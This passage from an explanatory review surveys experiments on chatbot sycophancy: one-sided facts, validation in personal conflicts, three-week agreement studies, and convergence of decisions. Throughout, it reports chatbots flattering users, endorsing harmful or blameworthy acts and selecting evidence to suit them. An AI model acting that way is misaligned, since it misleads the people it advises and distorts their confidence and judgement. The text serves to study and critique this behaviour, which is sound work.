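| Strongly sycophantic | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

The chatbot versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in how much their confidence rose. Average confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale. The study had no group without a chatbot, so part of this rise may have come from thinking about the subject for several minutes and then answering the same question again.

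The objective chatbot made some people less sure of themselves. Confidence fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective chatbot (about 20) and 3.6 per cent of those with the default one (about 5). The estimated odds of a fall were five times as high with the objective chatbot, but the confidence interval is wide, from about two times to nearly fourteen. A test across all four versions of the chatbot fell just short of significance after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they examined (p = 0.056).

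If agreement protected people's confidence, the strongly sycophantic chatbot should have produced the fewest falls, but that column shows more for it than for the default one. The difference may be due to chance, or some people may distrust a chatbot that agrees with everything, as Eisikovits and Turner suggested. The clearest contrast comes from a chatbot that created doubt, as in the number game and the programming study.

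Opinions moved away from neutral in fewer discussions with the objective chatbot, but Naveed and Fain report this figure only descriptively. They did find that people who used it moved about a third of a point further towards disagreeing with the proposals than people who used the default version. All three proposals call for a new rule or standard, so a chatbot that raised practical objections would have pushed everyone towards disagreement, including people who already disagreed.

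The default version was quite agreeable. In one test where an impartial model would side with the user half the time, the default version did so 71.7 per cent of the time, compared with 54.8 per cent for the objective version and 89.5 per cent for the strongly sycophantic one. Making an already agreeable chatbot more agreeable therefore made no detectable difference, though with about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a small one.

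Conlon and Schwardmann mention another largely null result, from Sun and Wang's study of attitudes towards self-driving cars. People trusted the AI more when it agreed with them without flattering them, but their attitudes to the cars stayed much the same.

### One-sided facts and validation

An agreeable chatbot usually tells someone who supports gun control that their view is thoughtful and gives them statistics that support it. Rathje and colleagues separated these two behaviors in their third experiment. They assigned 1,183 people to chatbots based on GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Some of the agreeable chatbots supplied facts on the user's side, while others validated the user without supplying any facts. They divided the disagreeable chatbots the same way.

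One-sided facts drove the changes in how extreme and certain people's opinions were, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. This is the most direct evidence from human participants for the concern about one-sided selection. It also fits the results of the number game, where selection seemed to matter more than praise. Removing compliments from a chatbot might therefore make it less pleasant to use without reducing its effect on opinions.

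A chatbot told to supply facts may invent some of them, so the experiment shows the effect of one-sided factual content, not necessarily of true statements alone. The researchers also left out the default chatbot this time, so the experiment explains how a chatbot told to agree can change opinions, but not how often an ordinary chatbot selects facts one-sidedly enough to do so.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a similar contrast for ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Participants received information that favoured or opposed the system, in a neutral or highly sycophantic tone. The slant of the information strongly affected their attitudes, and the tone had a smaller, separate effect. Both effects were weaker among people who already knew about the system. The researchers assigned the slant at random, regardless of participants'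 prior views, so the results are evidence about selected information in general. A sycophantic chatbot would select information that fits the user's existing views, and the user may well be easier to persuade in that direction.

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied spoken conversations with a chatbot. They asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Three groups then talked to GPT-4o for up to twelve minutes. The researchers instructed the chatbot to maintain that feminism had gone too far with one group and that it had not gone far enough with another, and assigned it no position with the third. A control group recorded their views aloud without any AI, which is a better comparison than silence because explaining an opinion can change it.

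The chatbot moved people towards whichever position it was assigned, and moved them further when that position was pro-feminist. The chatbot with no assigned position also moved opinions in the pro-feminist direction. If it had mainly strengthened people's existing beliefs, the two camps should have moved apart, but on average they shifted the same way.

Frantzi and colleagues found sycophancy in nearly all the conversations but no association between it and opinion change. This is weak evidence that sycophancy has no effect on opinions, because there were few non-sycophantic conversations for comparison and the researchers did not vary sycophancy at random. Their definition also included disagreement so soft that it left the user's position effectively unchallenged. The study does show that a chatbot can be deferential in manner and still persuade people of something they did not believe.

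### How often chatbots take the user's side

Personal conflicts are a harder test for a chatbot than policy questions because the chatbot usually gets only one person's account. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human judgments and reported that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This reads like a ratio, as if the models gave 149 affirmations for every 100 from people. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* similarly gives one of the component figures as "48 percent more than humans did".

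The figures are percentage points. The preprint of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives the underlying counts. On a set of 3,027 requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39 per cent of the replies that took a clear position. The models' rates ranged from 77 to 94 per cent and averaged about 87 per cent, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high.

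The overall figure of 49 appears to be the average of three results: 48 points for general advice, 51 for posts from the Reddit forum about quarrels, and 47 for statements describing harmful or dishonest acts. These don't all measure the same thing. As in ELEPHANT, other readers had blamed the writer of every forum post, so the human endorsement rate was automatically zero, though new readers would probably have excused some of the writers. The harmful acts had no human comparison, so 47 per cent is just the rate at which the models endorsed them.

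The headline percentages also leave out replies that took no clear position, which were the majority for both people and models. Counting every reply to the general requests gives different results.

| Source of advice | Explicitly endorsed the action | Explicitly criticised it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% |

GPT-4o endorsed users only somewhat more often than people did, and two of the smaller models endorsed them about as often as people or slightly less. The models differed more consistently from people in how rarely they criticised users, which none did in more than about 7 per cent of its replies. The human advice came from professional columnists and from highly rated comments on Reddit, where bluntness may be more popular than among friends. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the models are now old.

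### Being in the right

Cheng and colleagues then tested how this kind of approval affects people. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from the forum. In one, a man announces his wife's pregnancy to his family shortly after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Forum readers had blamed the writer in each case, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read either GPT-4o's approving reply or a rewritten version that said they were in the wrong.

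In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers looked for low-stakes disputes with reasonable arguments on both sides, such as not inviting a sibling to a small party. They instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both had to remain polite and empathetic.

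Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change something about themselves. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with approval than with disapproval.

| Experiment | People | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
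| Imagined conflict, with advice labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither warm wording nor the label made a significant difference to either rating. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approval. Writing a letter is closer to real conduct than giving a rating, but nobody sent the letters, and this analysis was exploratory.

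The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, but still substantial for a single conversation. The approving group's average was 1.04 points, or 25 per cent, higher than the disapproving group's, so the two averages were roughly 5.2 and 4.2. We don't know what these people would have averaged without the conversation. If it was 5.2, the approving chatbot had no effect on the average, and the disapproving one persuaded people that they had behaved worse than they thought. If it was 4.7, each chatbot would account for half the gap.

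Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot, and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as implicit approval. This is a real difficulty, but they could have avoided it by including a group that had no conversation or by taking a rating before the chat. Conlon and Schwardmann also object that the design can't identify the effect of using AI compared with using none.

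The disapproving chatbot was no fairer than the approving one, since it would have told even a blameless person that they had behaved unacceptably. The approving chatbot was more realistic. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations to continue, both endorsed users about as often as the approving chatbot did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people would feel less justified, and more willing to make amends, if their usual chatbot took the other side, but it doesn't establish whether their usual chatbot has made them more stubborn.

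The approving chatbot may have changed people's ratings by leaving out the other person's point of view. It mentioned how the other person might see things in fewer than 10 per cent of its replies, while the disapproving one did so far more often. Someone whose adviser never brings up the sister-in-law's grief has less reason to apologise to her, even if everything the adviser says is true. This finding was exploratory, and the chatbots' instructions probably produced much of the difference, so it doesn't show that omission caused the change in ratings.

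*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner, Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that did include a neutral chatbot. In it, 1,099 people considered conflict scenarios in a single conversation. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who talked to a neutral one did, and they were no less willing to take that person's perspective.

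This result doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, because blaming someone else is not quite the opposite of feeling in the right. But it makes it more likely that disapproval produced a good part of the effect in those experiments. Another possibility is that people hear neutral replies as approval. Both chatbots in the later experiment may then have left them feeling more justified than before, which a comparison between the two would not reveal.

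### Three weeks of agreement

Most of these experiments involve one conversation, whereas the formal models predict harm that builds up over many. Ibrahim and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people, the longest of which lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. In that study, three groups discussed personal matters such as relationships, careers and habits every other day with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot. The agreeable chatbot affirmed people's views and reasoning, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned both. A fourth group used no AI.

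After each conversation, participants rated how certain they were of their perspective. People with the agreeable chatbot were more certain than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those with the neutral one. This suggests that being challenged made people less certain. A study without the neutral chatbot would probably have reported instead that agreement makes people more certain.

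Certainty also stayed level or declined slightly over the three weeks, so there was no sign of a spiral. This doesn't refute the models, because their simulated users ask about one question a hundred times, while these participants chose from 16 topics and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. The study tested whether steady agreement makes people generally surer of themselves, and found no evidence that it does.

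In a shorter study with 391 people, participants rated the agreeable chatbot higher than the neutral one for providing certainty. This does not necessarily contradict the previous finding, because participants were rating how much confidence and clarity about next steps the chatbot had given them. People may credit a chatbot with making things clearer without being any surer of their own perspective than they would have been after neutral advice.

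A change in where people were inclined to go for advice did persist. They generally preferred close friends and family to the chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the agreeable chatbot than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted throughout. Of the measures taken after each conversation, only feeling understood by the chatbot increased over time, and it increased faster with the agreeable version.

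People who used the agreeable chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 58 per cent of the agreeable group would fall below the neutral group's average, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. The researchers had registered this measure in advance only as an exploratory one, so the result needs to be replicated. They found no reduction in the time people spent with others.

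In a separate study of 592 people, one agreeable conversation made participants expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them. They also felt more strongly that they had talked the matter through enough. When another 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance.

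These results suggest that agreement can affect beliefs indirectly. A person who has talked a problem through with a chatbot and feels no need to raise it with a friend will not hear the friend's view. In the simulations of convinced users, outside information stopped beliefs from drifting, so losing a little of it could matter even if no single conversation makes anyone more certain. This is still a conjecture, because the participants saw other people as much as before and nobody measured what they talked about.

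### When there is no right answer

The title of Rathje and colleagues' paper refers to overconfidence, but the political experiments measured certainty. Overconfidence is more certainty than a belief deserves, so showing it requires some idea of how much certainty the belief deserves. The number game had a correct answer to judge certainty against, whereas support for gun control depends partly on how a person weighs liberty against safety.

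People can also become more certain for good reasons. Someone who has spent ten minutes explaining why they favour universal healthcare may understand their own priorities better and so say they are surer of their attitude. A fall in certainty is equally hard to interpret. The disagreeable chatbots made people less sure, which would help someone who had been too sure but harm someone whose view was well founded.

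Researchers can detect overconfidence on a disputed question of fact without knowing the answer. Suppose 100 people believe that a particular gun law reduced murders, 100 believe it did not, and all of them are 70 per cent confident. One group must be wrong, so half of the 200 are right, and their confidence is 20 points too high on average. If a chatbot agrees with everyone and they all become 80 per cent confident, the excess grows to 30 points, whichever side is correct.

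Rathje and colleagues recruited roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, as this method requires. However, the participants rated their attitudes to policies, not the probability that a specific claim was true. Two people can hold opposite attitudes to a policy without either being wrong about a fact. An experiment that asked both groups about the same factual claim could show whether a chatbot's agreement makes them overconfident.

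Self-ratings are a little easier to judge. In the political experiments, the agreeable chatbots raised people's belief that they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. A short chat about immigration does not make anyone more intelligent, so the increase can't reflect a real improvement. It could have corrected some people's tendency to underrate themselves, but if a group already rates itself above average, a further rise probably makes its ratings less accurate.

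Ibrahim and colleagues did not find the same effect after three weeks. People who used the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about as favourably against the average person as those who used the neutral one. They were slightly more inclined to rate themselves above specific people in their lives, but the difference was not statistically significant. Intellectual humility, or willingness to accept that one might be wrong, was nearly identical in the two groups.

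In the imagined conflicts that Cheng and colleagues used, the verdict of the forum's readers provides a rough standard for who was right, though a popular verdict can be wrong. People who received approval moved further from that verdict than people who received disapproval. The real conflicts had no verdict, and the researchers had deliberately looked for cases that reasonable people could see either way, so a participant who rated themselves 5 out of 7 for being in the right may have been correct. If both parties to a quarrel consulted an agreeable chatbot and became surer of their own side, at least one of them would have become less accurate, unless both had been too hard on themselves at first. But the experiment included only one party to each quarrel.

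## Experiments on decisions, where advice drew people together

Most of the experiments so far recorded opinions, self-ratings or answers to puzzles, and few included a group without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann studied people's choices, often with real money, and compared those made after a chat with those made without one. Although their chatbot was sycophantic, people who first leaned opposite ways ended up closer together.

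### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

The experiment took place in March 2026 with 1,510 American adults. Each made ten decisions drawn at random from 30. These included splitting money between savings and a share fund, estimating a tax bill and deciding how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser. Conlon and Schwardmann took the tasks from earlier work by Enke and colleagues, so they could not pick ones that suited a particular result.

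In one task, a version of the dictator game, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The amount sent was doubled, but had a 10 per cent chance of being lost. Participants first answered two questions to show they understood the rules, then said whether they were leaning towards sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". In a third of cases they went straight to the decision. Otherwise they first discussed it for about three minutes with a default chatbot or a more sycophantic one, whose instructions had an extra line about helping people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Half of the roughly 10,000 conversations used GPT-4o and half GPT-5.2. Each participant did ten tasks, which covered all three conditions.

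The opening message to the chatbot included which way the person was leaning. Participants could edit it, but only about 14 per cent did, so the chatbot nearly always had enough information to give the answer that would please them.

Divergence is the gap between the average choices of the two leaning groups. Suppose people who lean towards giving send $2.00 on average without a chatbot, and the others send $0.80. The gap is $1.20. Choices have converged if the averages after a chat are $1.90 and $0.90, a gap of $1.00, and diverged if they are $2.10 and $0.70, a gap of $1.40. To combine results measured in dollars, percentages and hours, Conlon and Schwardmann expressed each gap in standard deviations, a measure of how widely choices varied among people who had no chat.

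### Sycophantic advice, closer choices

To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 considerations that favoured one choice or the other, and a language model recorded which ones the chatbot raised in each conversation. On average, 62 per cent of the considerations the default chatbot raised favoured the user's leaning. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration that supported that leaning than one that didn't. The language model agreed with human readers 79 per cent of the time, and human readers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time.

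Without a chat, the two groups' choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The default chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and both groups moved by similar amounts. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. Divergence was at least marginally significant in only one task, about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, and one such result in 30 could easily occur by chance.

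The 0.22 figure is probably a little high. Three tasks offered only two options, such as cooperating with a partner or not. Someone set on one option can only move towards the other, so a chat that merely made people less consistent would also narrow the gap. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced these choices with ratings of how certain people were about the better option, the overall convergence fell to between 0.13 and 0.14, still clearly different from zero.

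With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77 per cent of the considerations favoured the user's leaning, and the convergence almost disappeared. The gap was 0.03 standard deviations narrower than without a chat, which is not a significant difference, and the margin of error allows an average divergence of at most about 0.04. GPT-4o still drew people together under these instructions, but GPT-5.2 had no detectable effect. Sycophancy therefore pushed people apart, but something else in the conversations pulled them together at least as strongly.

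### What pulled people together

Most of the default chatbot's considerations favoured the user, but 38 per cent did not. In one published conversation, a participant leaned towards giving little to a fund shared by three people. The chatbot suggested 40 to 50 per cent as a middle ground, explained that each dollar contributed would return only 40 cents to the giver, and worked out what everyone would receive if they all gave the maximum. The participant gave $1.61 of a possible $3. Another participant with the same leaning told the more sycophantic chatbot that people had been ungenerous in the past. The chatbot called this experience "a valuable guide", and the participant gave nothing.

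Two conversations are weak evidence, but the wider data fit the same pattern. Choices converged more when the default chatbot stated more checkable facts, and less when a larger share of its considerations favoured the user. The balance of considerations predicted the outcome better than flattery did, which fits the evidence from political conversations that one-sided facts matter more than praise. The length of the chat made no difference. These are correlations, though, and people open to changing their minds may ask questions that draw out more facts.

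The considerations favoured the user's leaning by 62 to 38, so it is still puzzling that they did not push people further in that direction. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that people gave opposing points more weight because those points were less familiar. They suggest instead that people expect some slant and correct for it, as in their formal model.

Another possible explanation is that chatbots tend to recommend compromises. As well as suggesting a middle ground in the shared-fund example, chatbots offered one participant who preferred savings an 80/20 split and told another who preferred shares that an even split might bring peace of mind. Such suggestions could move both groups towards the middle without teaching them anything. The researchers did not test this explanation.

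People can also converge on a chatbot's own preference. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in analysing cause and effect an AI agent to help with a set of data. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's favoured option in 86 per cent of these decisions, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. If all their agents had favoured the same options, the specialists would have agreed with each other far more, for reasons unrelated to the data. Convergence is therefore evidence of better judgement only if people also become more accurate.

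### Did confidence rise in step with accuracy?

On the seven of 30 tasks that had a correct answer, the default chatbot reduced people's average error by 0.12 standard deviations. People also became more certain of their decisions. The table shows the difference between each chatbot and no chat, in standard deviations. Where two figures appear, they come from analyses with and without adjustment for differences between people and tasks.

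| Change compared with no chat | Default chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 or −0.04 |
| Certainty about the decision, same tasks | +0.16 or +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Certainty about the decision, other tasks | +0.13 or +0.12 | +0.20 or +0.19 |
| Gap between the two groups' confidence that the right answer was on a given side | −0.07 or −0.05 | +0.12 |

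With the default chatbot, the fall in error and the rise in certainty are not comparable, though they look well matched, because the first is measured relative to how much people's errors vary and the second relative to how much their certainty ratings vary. For example, if people's average certainty rose from 60 to 65 per cent while the share who were right rose from 40 to 42 per cent, people would be more accurate, but their overconfidence would have grown from 20 points to 23.

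Conlon and Schwardmann asked people how certain they were that the best answer lay within a small range of their own. For the seven tasks with a correct answer, the researchers could check how often it fell within that range, but they report only the average changes. The default chatbot's users had some reason to be more confident, but we can't tell whether their confidence rose by the right amount.

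The results for the more sycophantic chatbot are more worrying. On the tasks with a correct answer, it raised certainty at least as much as the default chatbot did, but its effect on accuracy was indistinguishable from zero in the adjusted analysis. This is only a hint of a difference, because the two chatbots' effects on accuracy did not differ significantly.

On the other 23 tasks, the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty by about 0.07 standard deviations more than the default one, a clearly significant difference. It also stated fewer facts, so people became surer after receiving less information, as one would expect if agreement itself raises confidence. These tasks had no correct answers, so nobody can prove that the extra certainty was unwarranted, and reassurance may have helped some people recognise what they wanted.

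The last row of the table comes from a different question, in which participants rated how certain they were that the right answer was above or below a fixed point. In the dictator game, for example, that point was sending $1.50. After talking to the more sycophantic chatbot, the two groups were further apart in their certainty, even though their choices were not. A person might send the same $2 as before but be more certain that the right amount is above $1.50.

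This is close to the harm that the formal models predict, and a study that recorded only choices would not have detected it. Conlon and Schwardmann discuss this measure only for the default chatbot, which did not increase the gap. The result for the more sycophantic chatbot appears in an appendix table.

Naveed and Fain found no such difference in confidence between their chatbots, but with only 200 people in their study, they could easily have missed a difference of 0.07 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison with a control group that had no chat suggests that the conversation itself makes people more certain, though the control group also had about three minutes less to think.

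### What researchers had expected

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked them to predict the results. Most (84.7 per cent) correctly expected the default chatbot to be sycophantic, but 82.3 per cent expected a sycophantic chatbot to make people's choices diverge. Only 10 per cent predicted at least as much convergence as the experiment found.

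Most of those who predicted convergence did so because they wrongly expected obvious flattery to backfire and make people reconsider. If that were the reason, the more sycophantic chatbot should have produced more convergence, but it produced less. Only 2.4 per cent predicted both that the default chatbot would draw people together and that extra sycophancy would weaken this effect.

The survey asked about sycophancy before asking about its effects, and the researchers acknowledge that this order may have encouraged pessimistic forecasts. The forecasts still help to answer the objection that nobody would expect harm in these tasks, because most respondents expected harm after reading descriptions of all 30.

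### Other chatbots and what users want

The result would matter less if most chatbots were more sycophantic than the ones in the experiment, so Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. All of them raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the default chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the version with the extra instruction. Sycophancy showed no significant trend among models released since 2024.

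This comparison used only each model's first reply. Luthra's tests with simulated users showed that a model can become more agreeable as a conversation goes on, so first replies may not reflect how agreeable a model is later.

Participants slightly preferred the default chatbot to the more sycophantic one, so these results don't suggest that customer demand would lead companies to make their chatbots more sycophantic. On five-point scales, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot for a later task, though this difference was only marginally significant.

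In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, the agreeable chatbot was the most popular of the three. Both results make sense if people like a certain amount of agreement and the default chatbot already provides it. This is reassuring about the future, but it also gives companies little commercial reason to make chatbots less sycophantic than they are now.

Participants were more interested in discussing complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less interested in discussing moral ones. They did not seek out the chatbot more for decisions where it made people's choices converge less.

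### People who rarely use AI

Choices converged by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly, compared with 0.10 among those who used it less. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that experienced users have learned how much slant to expect. This explanation would also fit the study of programming students, in which sycophancy harmed frequent chatbot users less.

But the figures for the more sycophantic chatbot suggest a different explanation. Both groups converged by only about 0.03 with that version, so the extra sycophancy reduced convergence by about 0.23 among frequent users and 0.06 among the others. If frequent users were simply better at seeing through the slant, extra slant probably wouldn't have affected them more. Perhaps they pay more attention to what a chatbot tells them, so they benefit more from good advice and suffer more from bad. Consistent with this,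 they rated the conversations as considerably more useful than the others did.

Another result supports the original explanation. People who already asked AI for personal advice converged by 0.11 even with the more sycophantic chatbot, while other people did not converge. None of these comparisons is conclusive, because AI users often differ from non-users in many other ways.

### Other studies with a no-AI control group

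In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. The study had 572 participants, some of whom served as advisers. The others decided either alone, after an online chat with another participant, or after a chat with a GPT-5.5 chatbot. The human and chatbot advisers received similar instructions, and neither was told to agree.

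The chatbot affirmed the person's plan in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. This is a fairer comparison than one with replies from Reddit. The human advisers were strangers, though, and friends might have been more supportive.

Average donations were £25.80 after advice from the chatbot, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant. But the title's claim that neither kind of advice changes behaviour is too strong, because the chatbot's advice could have reduced donations by as much as £10 within the margin of error.

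An unchanged average could also hide divergence. If generous people gave £10 more after talking to the chatbot and selfish people gave £10 less, the average might not change. The control group never stated a first preference, so the researchers couldn't do as Conlon and Schwardmann did and compare the gap between generous and selfish people with and without advice.

When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the prize, it gave all £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts. But in conversation, it recommended giving an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The model accommodated people by recommending something close to what they would have done anyway, which may be why its advice had so little effect.

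The table sets these findings beside those of the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues.

| Experiment | Default chatbot compared with control | Chatbot told to agree compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann: 30 decisions | Choices converged and certainty rose | Choices did not change significantly, but confidence diverged |
| Rathje and colleagues: political attitudes | No effect | Attitudes became more extreme and more certain |
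| Maier and colleagues: a charity donation | No significant change in the average | Not tested |

No default chatbot in the table made people more extreme. When researchers told a chatbot to agree, people became more confident in the direction they already favoured, and in the political experiments their attitudes moved too. These studies therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest.

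Ibrahim and colleagues included a control group that used no AI for three weeks, but its members completed only the first and last surveys. The certainty ratings that other participants gave after each conversation therefore cannot be compared with equivalent ratings from the control group.

### Why other experiments found harm

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from what each chatbot was compared with. Neither Cheng and colleagues' study of quarrels nor Batista and Griffiths' number game included a group without a chatbot. Someone given only the first example in the number game would probably have done no better than the default group, so the game shows how much better the chatbot's examples could have been, but not that talking to it was worse than having no chatbot.

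A more important difference is whether people could have found the missing facts themselves. In most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the important facts were in the instructions, and participants had to show they understood them before starting. A chatbot could leave out the 10 per cent chance of losing the money, but the participant had already read about it. In the number game, as with the three favourable supplement trials, people could not tell what the chatbot had left out. One-sided selection should do most harm when the chatbot is a person's main source of facts, which this experiment rarely tested.

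The decisions also had little bearing on participants' sense of who they were. Most involved a few dollars or a hypothetical choice, and few people have a reputation to protect when they divide $3 with a stranger. Money gives people a reason to want accurate advice. But someone who has quarrelled with a sister has already acted and may want to believe they were right, which gives them a reason to want approval.

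Eight of the tasks had a moral side, such as sharing money or paying for a cure. The default chatbot's estimated effect on these tasks was 0.07 standard deviations towards convergence, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero or from the effect on the other tasks. This is weak evidence that the main result extends to moral questions, and even weaker evidence that it extends to personal conflicts.

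People with strong political views can still converge if the chatbot presents the other side. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to argue for their own position on subjects such as postal voting. Some debated or discussed the issue with a chatbot that took the opposite side, and others wrote an essay alone. Those who talked to the chatbot moved further towards the opposing view than those who wrote essays. The essay groups had only 58 people in total, and a chatbot assigned to disagree is not sycophantic. But the result suggests that the information a chatbot provides matters even on subjects that divide people by party.

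Length may also matter. The conversations in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment had only about nine messages, and neither that experiment nor the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues followed people who repeatedly returned to the same belief.

Conlon and Schwardmann accept that their findings do not rule out harm in every area, and say that agreement may have stronger effects in politics and conflicts between groups. They still conclude that present-day AI advice "tends to improve rather than harm judgment". Their evidence supports this for the seven tasks with correct answers. In the other 23, people's choices moved closer together and they felt surer, but neither is necessarily an improvement.

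Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo are running an experiment on how people respond to different levels of sycophancy and whether developers could adjust it for different users, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. The experiment focuses on AI as an economic adviser, so its results may have little bearing on people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel.

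## Why people may not notice

Someone who gets a sycophantic answer could notice that the chatbot agrees with them, that it has selected its evidence, or that their own confidence has risen. The supplement user, for example, reads accurate accounts of three favourable trials and goes from 60 to 98 per cent sure. Noticing the agreement would not protect them by itself, because an honest adviser would also agree with a user who was right. To judge what the agreement is worth, they would have to suspect that there are other trials, and they could not undo the harm without realising how far their confidence had moved.

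Interviews and forum posts offer some evidence of how people notice that a chatbot is agreeing with them, and ratings of bias and objectivity offer some evidence of whether they suspect that its information is selective. The evidence on whether people notice their own confidence rising is mostly indirect.

### Spotting the agreement

The 24 programming students in the experiment by Bo and colleagues each used a sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one, so they had a better chance than most people of seeing the difference. Interviewers asked afterwards whether they had noticed any difference, without hinting that there was one. Twelve had noticed nothing. Five mentioned the depth of the explanations, the formatting or the tone, and seven described something like sycophancy, such as a chatbot that reinforced their ideas or offered no alternatives.

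Bo and colleagues write in one summary of their results that 71 per cent detected no differences between the chatbots. The correct figure is 50 per cent, because theirs includes five students who did see a difference but did not describe it as sycophancy. The sample is also tiny. Seven of the 24 students spotted sycophancy, which is compatible with a rate of about 15 to 49 per cent among such students.

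General awareness of the problem seems to have done little to help students notice it. In interviews, 12 of the 24 students described everyday chatbots that gave inconsistent answers in order to agree. Four of those 12 had recognised sycophancy in the experiment, compared with three of the other 12. Frequent chatbot use and familiarity with the subject didn't predict who noticed. Sycophancy did less harm to frequent users in this study. If that result is real, something other than conscious detection probably protected them.

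Many students attributed the differences they saw between the chatbots to their own prompts. One thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because they had not asked open-ended questions. The second student was partly right, because both versions gave similar answers to open-ended questions in early trials. But people who blame their prompts for a chatbot's failings will try to ask better questions and keep trusting the answers.

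Outside the laboratory, some users notice when chatbots flatter them. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They searched for 73 words related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts from the second half of 2025, along with about 140,000 comments. People who write about flattery have usually noticed it, so the study shows how users detect sycophancy but not how many do.

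The most obvious clue was stock praise, such as an opening line that called an ordinary question beautiful or perfect. Other users tested the chatbot. One, who relied on ChatGPT for a startup, proposed deliberately weak business ideas and found that it supported every one. Some gave the same prompt to a rival chatbot or checked the answer against a search engine or a book. Others noticed that the answer reversed when they reframed the question.

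The startup owner's trap is a good test because it shows whether the chatbot ever says "no" to a bad idea. Checking for stock praise reveals only the chatbot's tone. Of these methods, consulting another source is the most likely to turn up missing evidence, though a user who asks a second chatbot the same leading question may get the same selection of evidence.

### What users do once they have noticed

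Many of the Reddit users tried to make ChatGPT less agreeable by giving it instructions. By a rough count based on word lists, about 8 per cent of the discussions were about custom prompts for this purpose. Users told it to challenge faulty reasoning, play a critical character, or list their blind spots. Others switched to a different chatbot or stopped discussing personal matters with any chatbot.

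Some users learned to ask neutral questions. One described someone who feels unwell after eating a banana and asks whether bananas are an allergen, which invites the chatbot to confirm the suspicion. The user recommended asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead. This would probably produce a more balanced answer, but it leaves out the symptom, which a doctor would want to know. A neutral question should still include evidence such as symptoms and leave out only the user's theory about the cause.

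Another user skipped the compliments and started reading where the content began. This saves time but may give a false sense of safety. In the political experiments, one-sided facts rather than validation drove the changes in attitude, so a reader who skips the praise but absorbs the facts is still taking in the more influential part.

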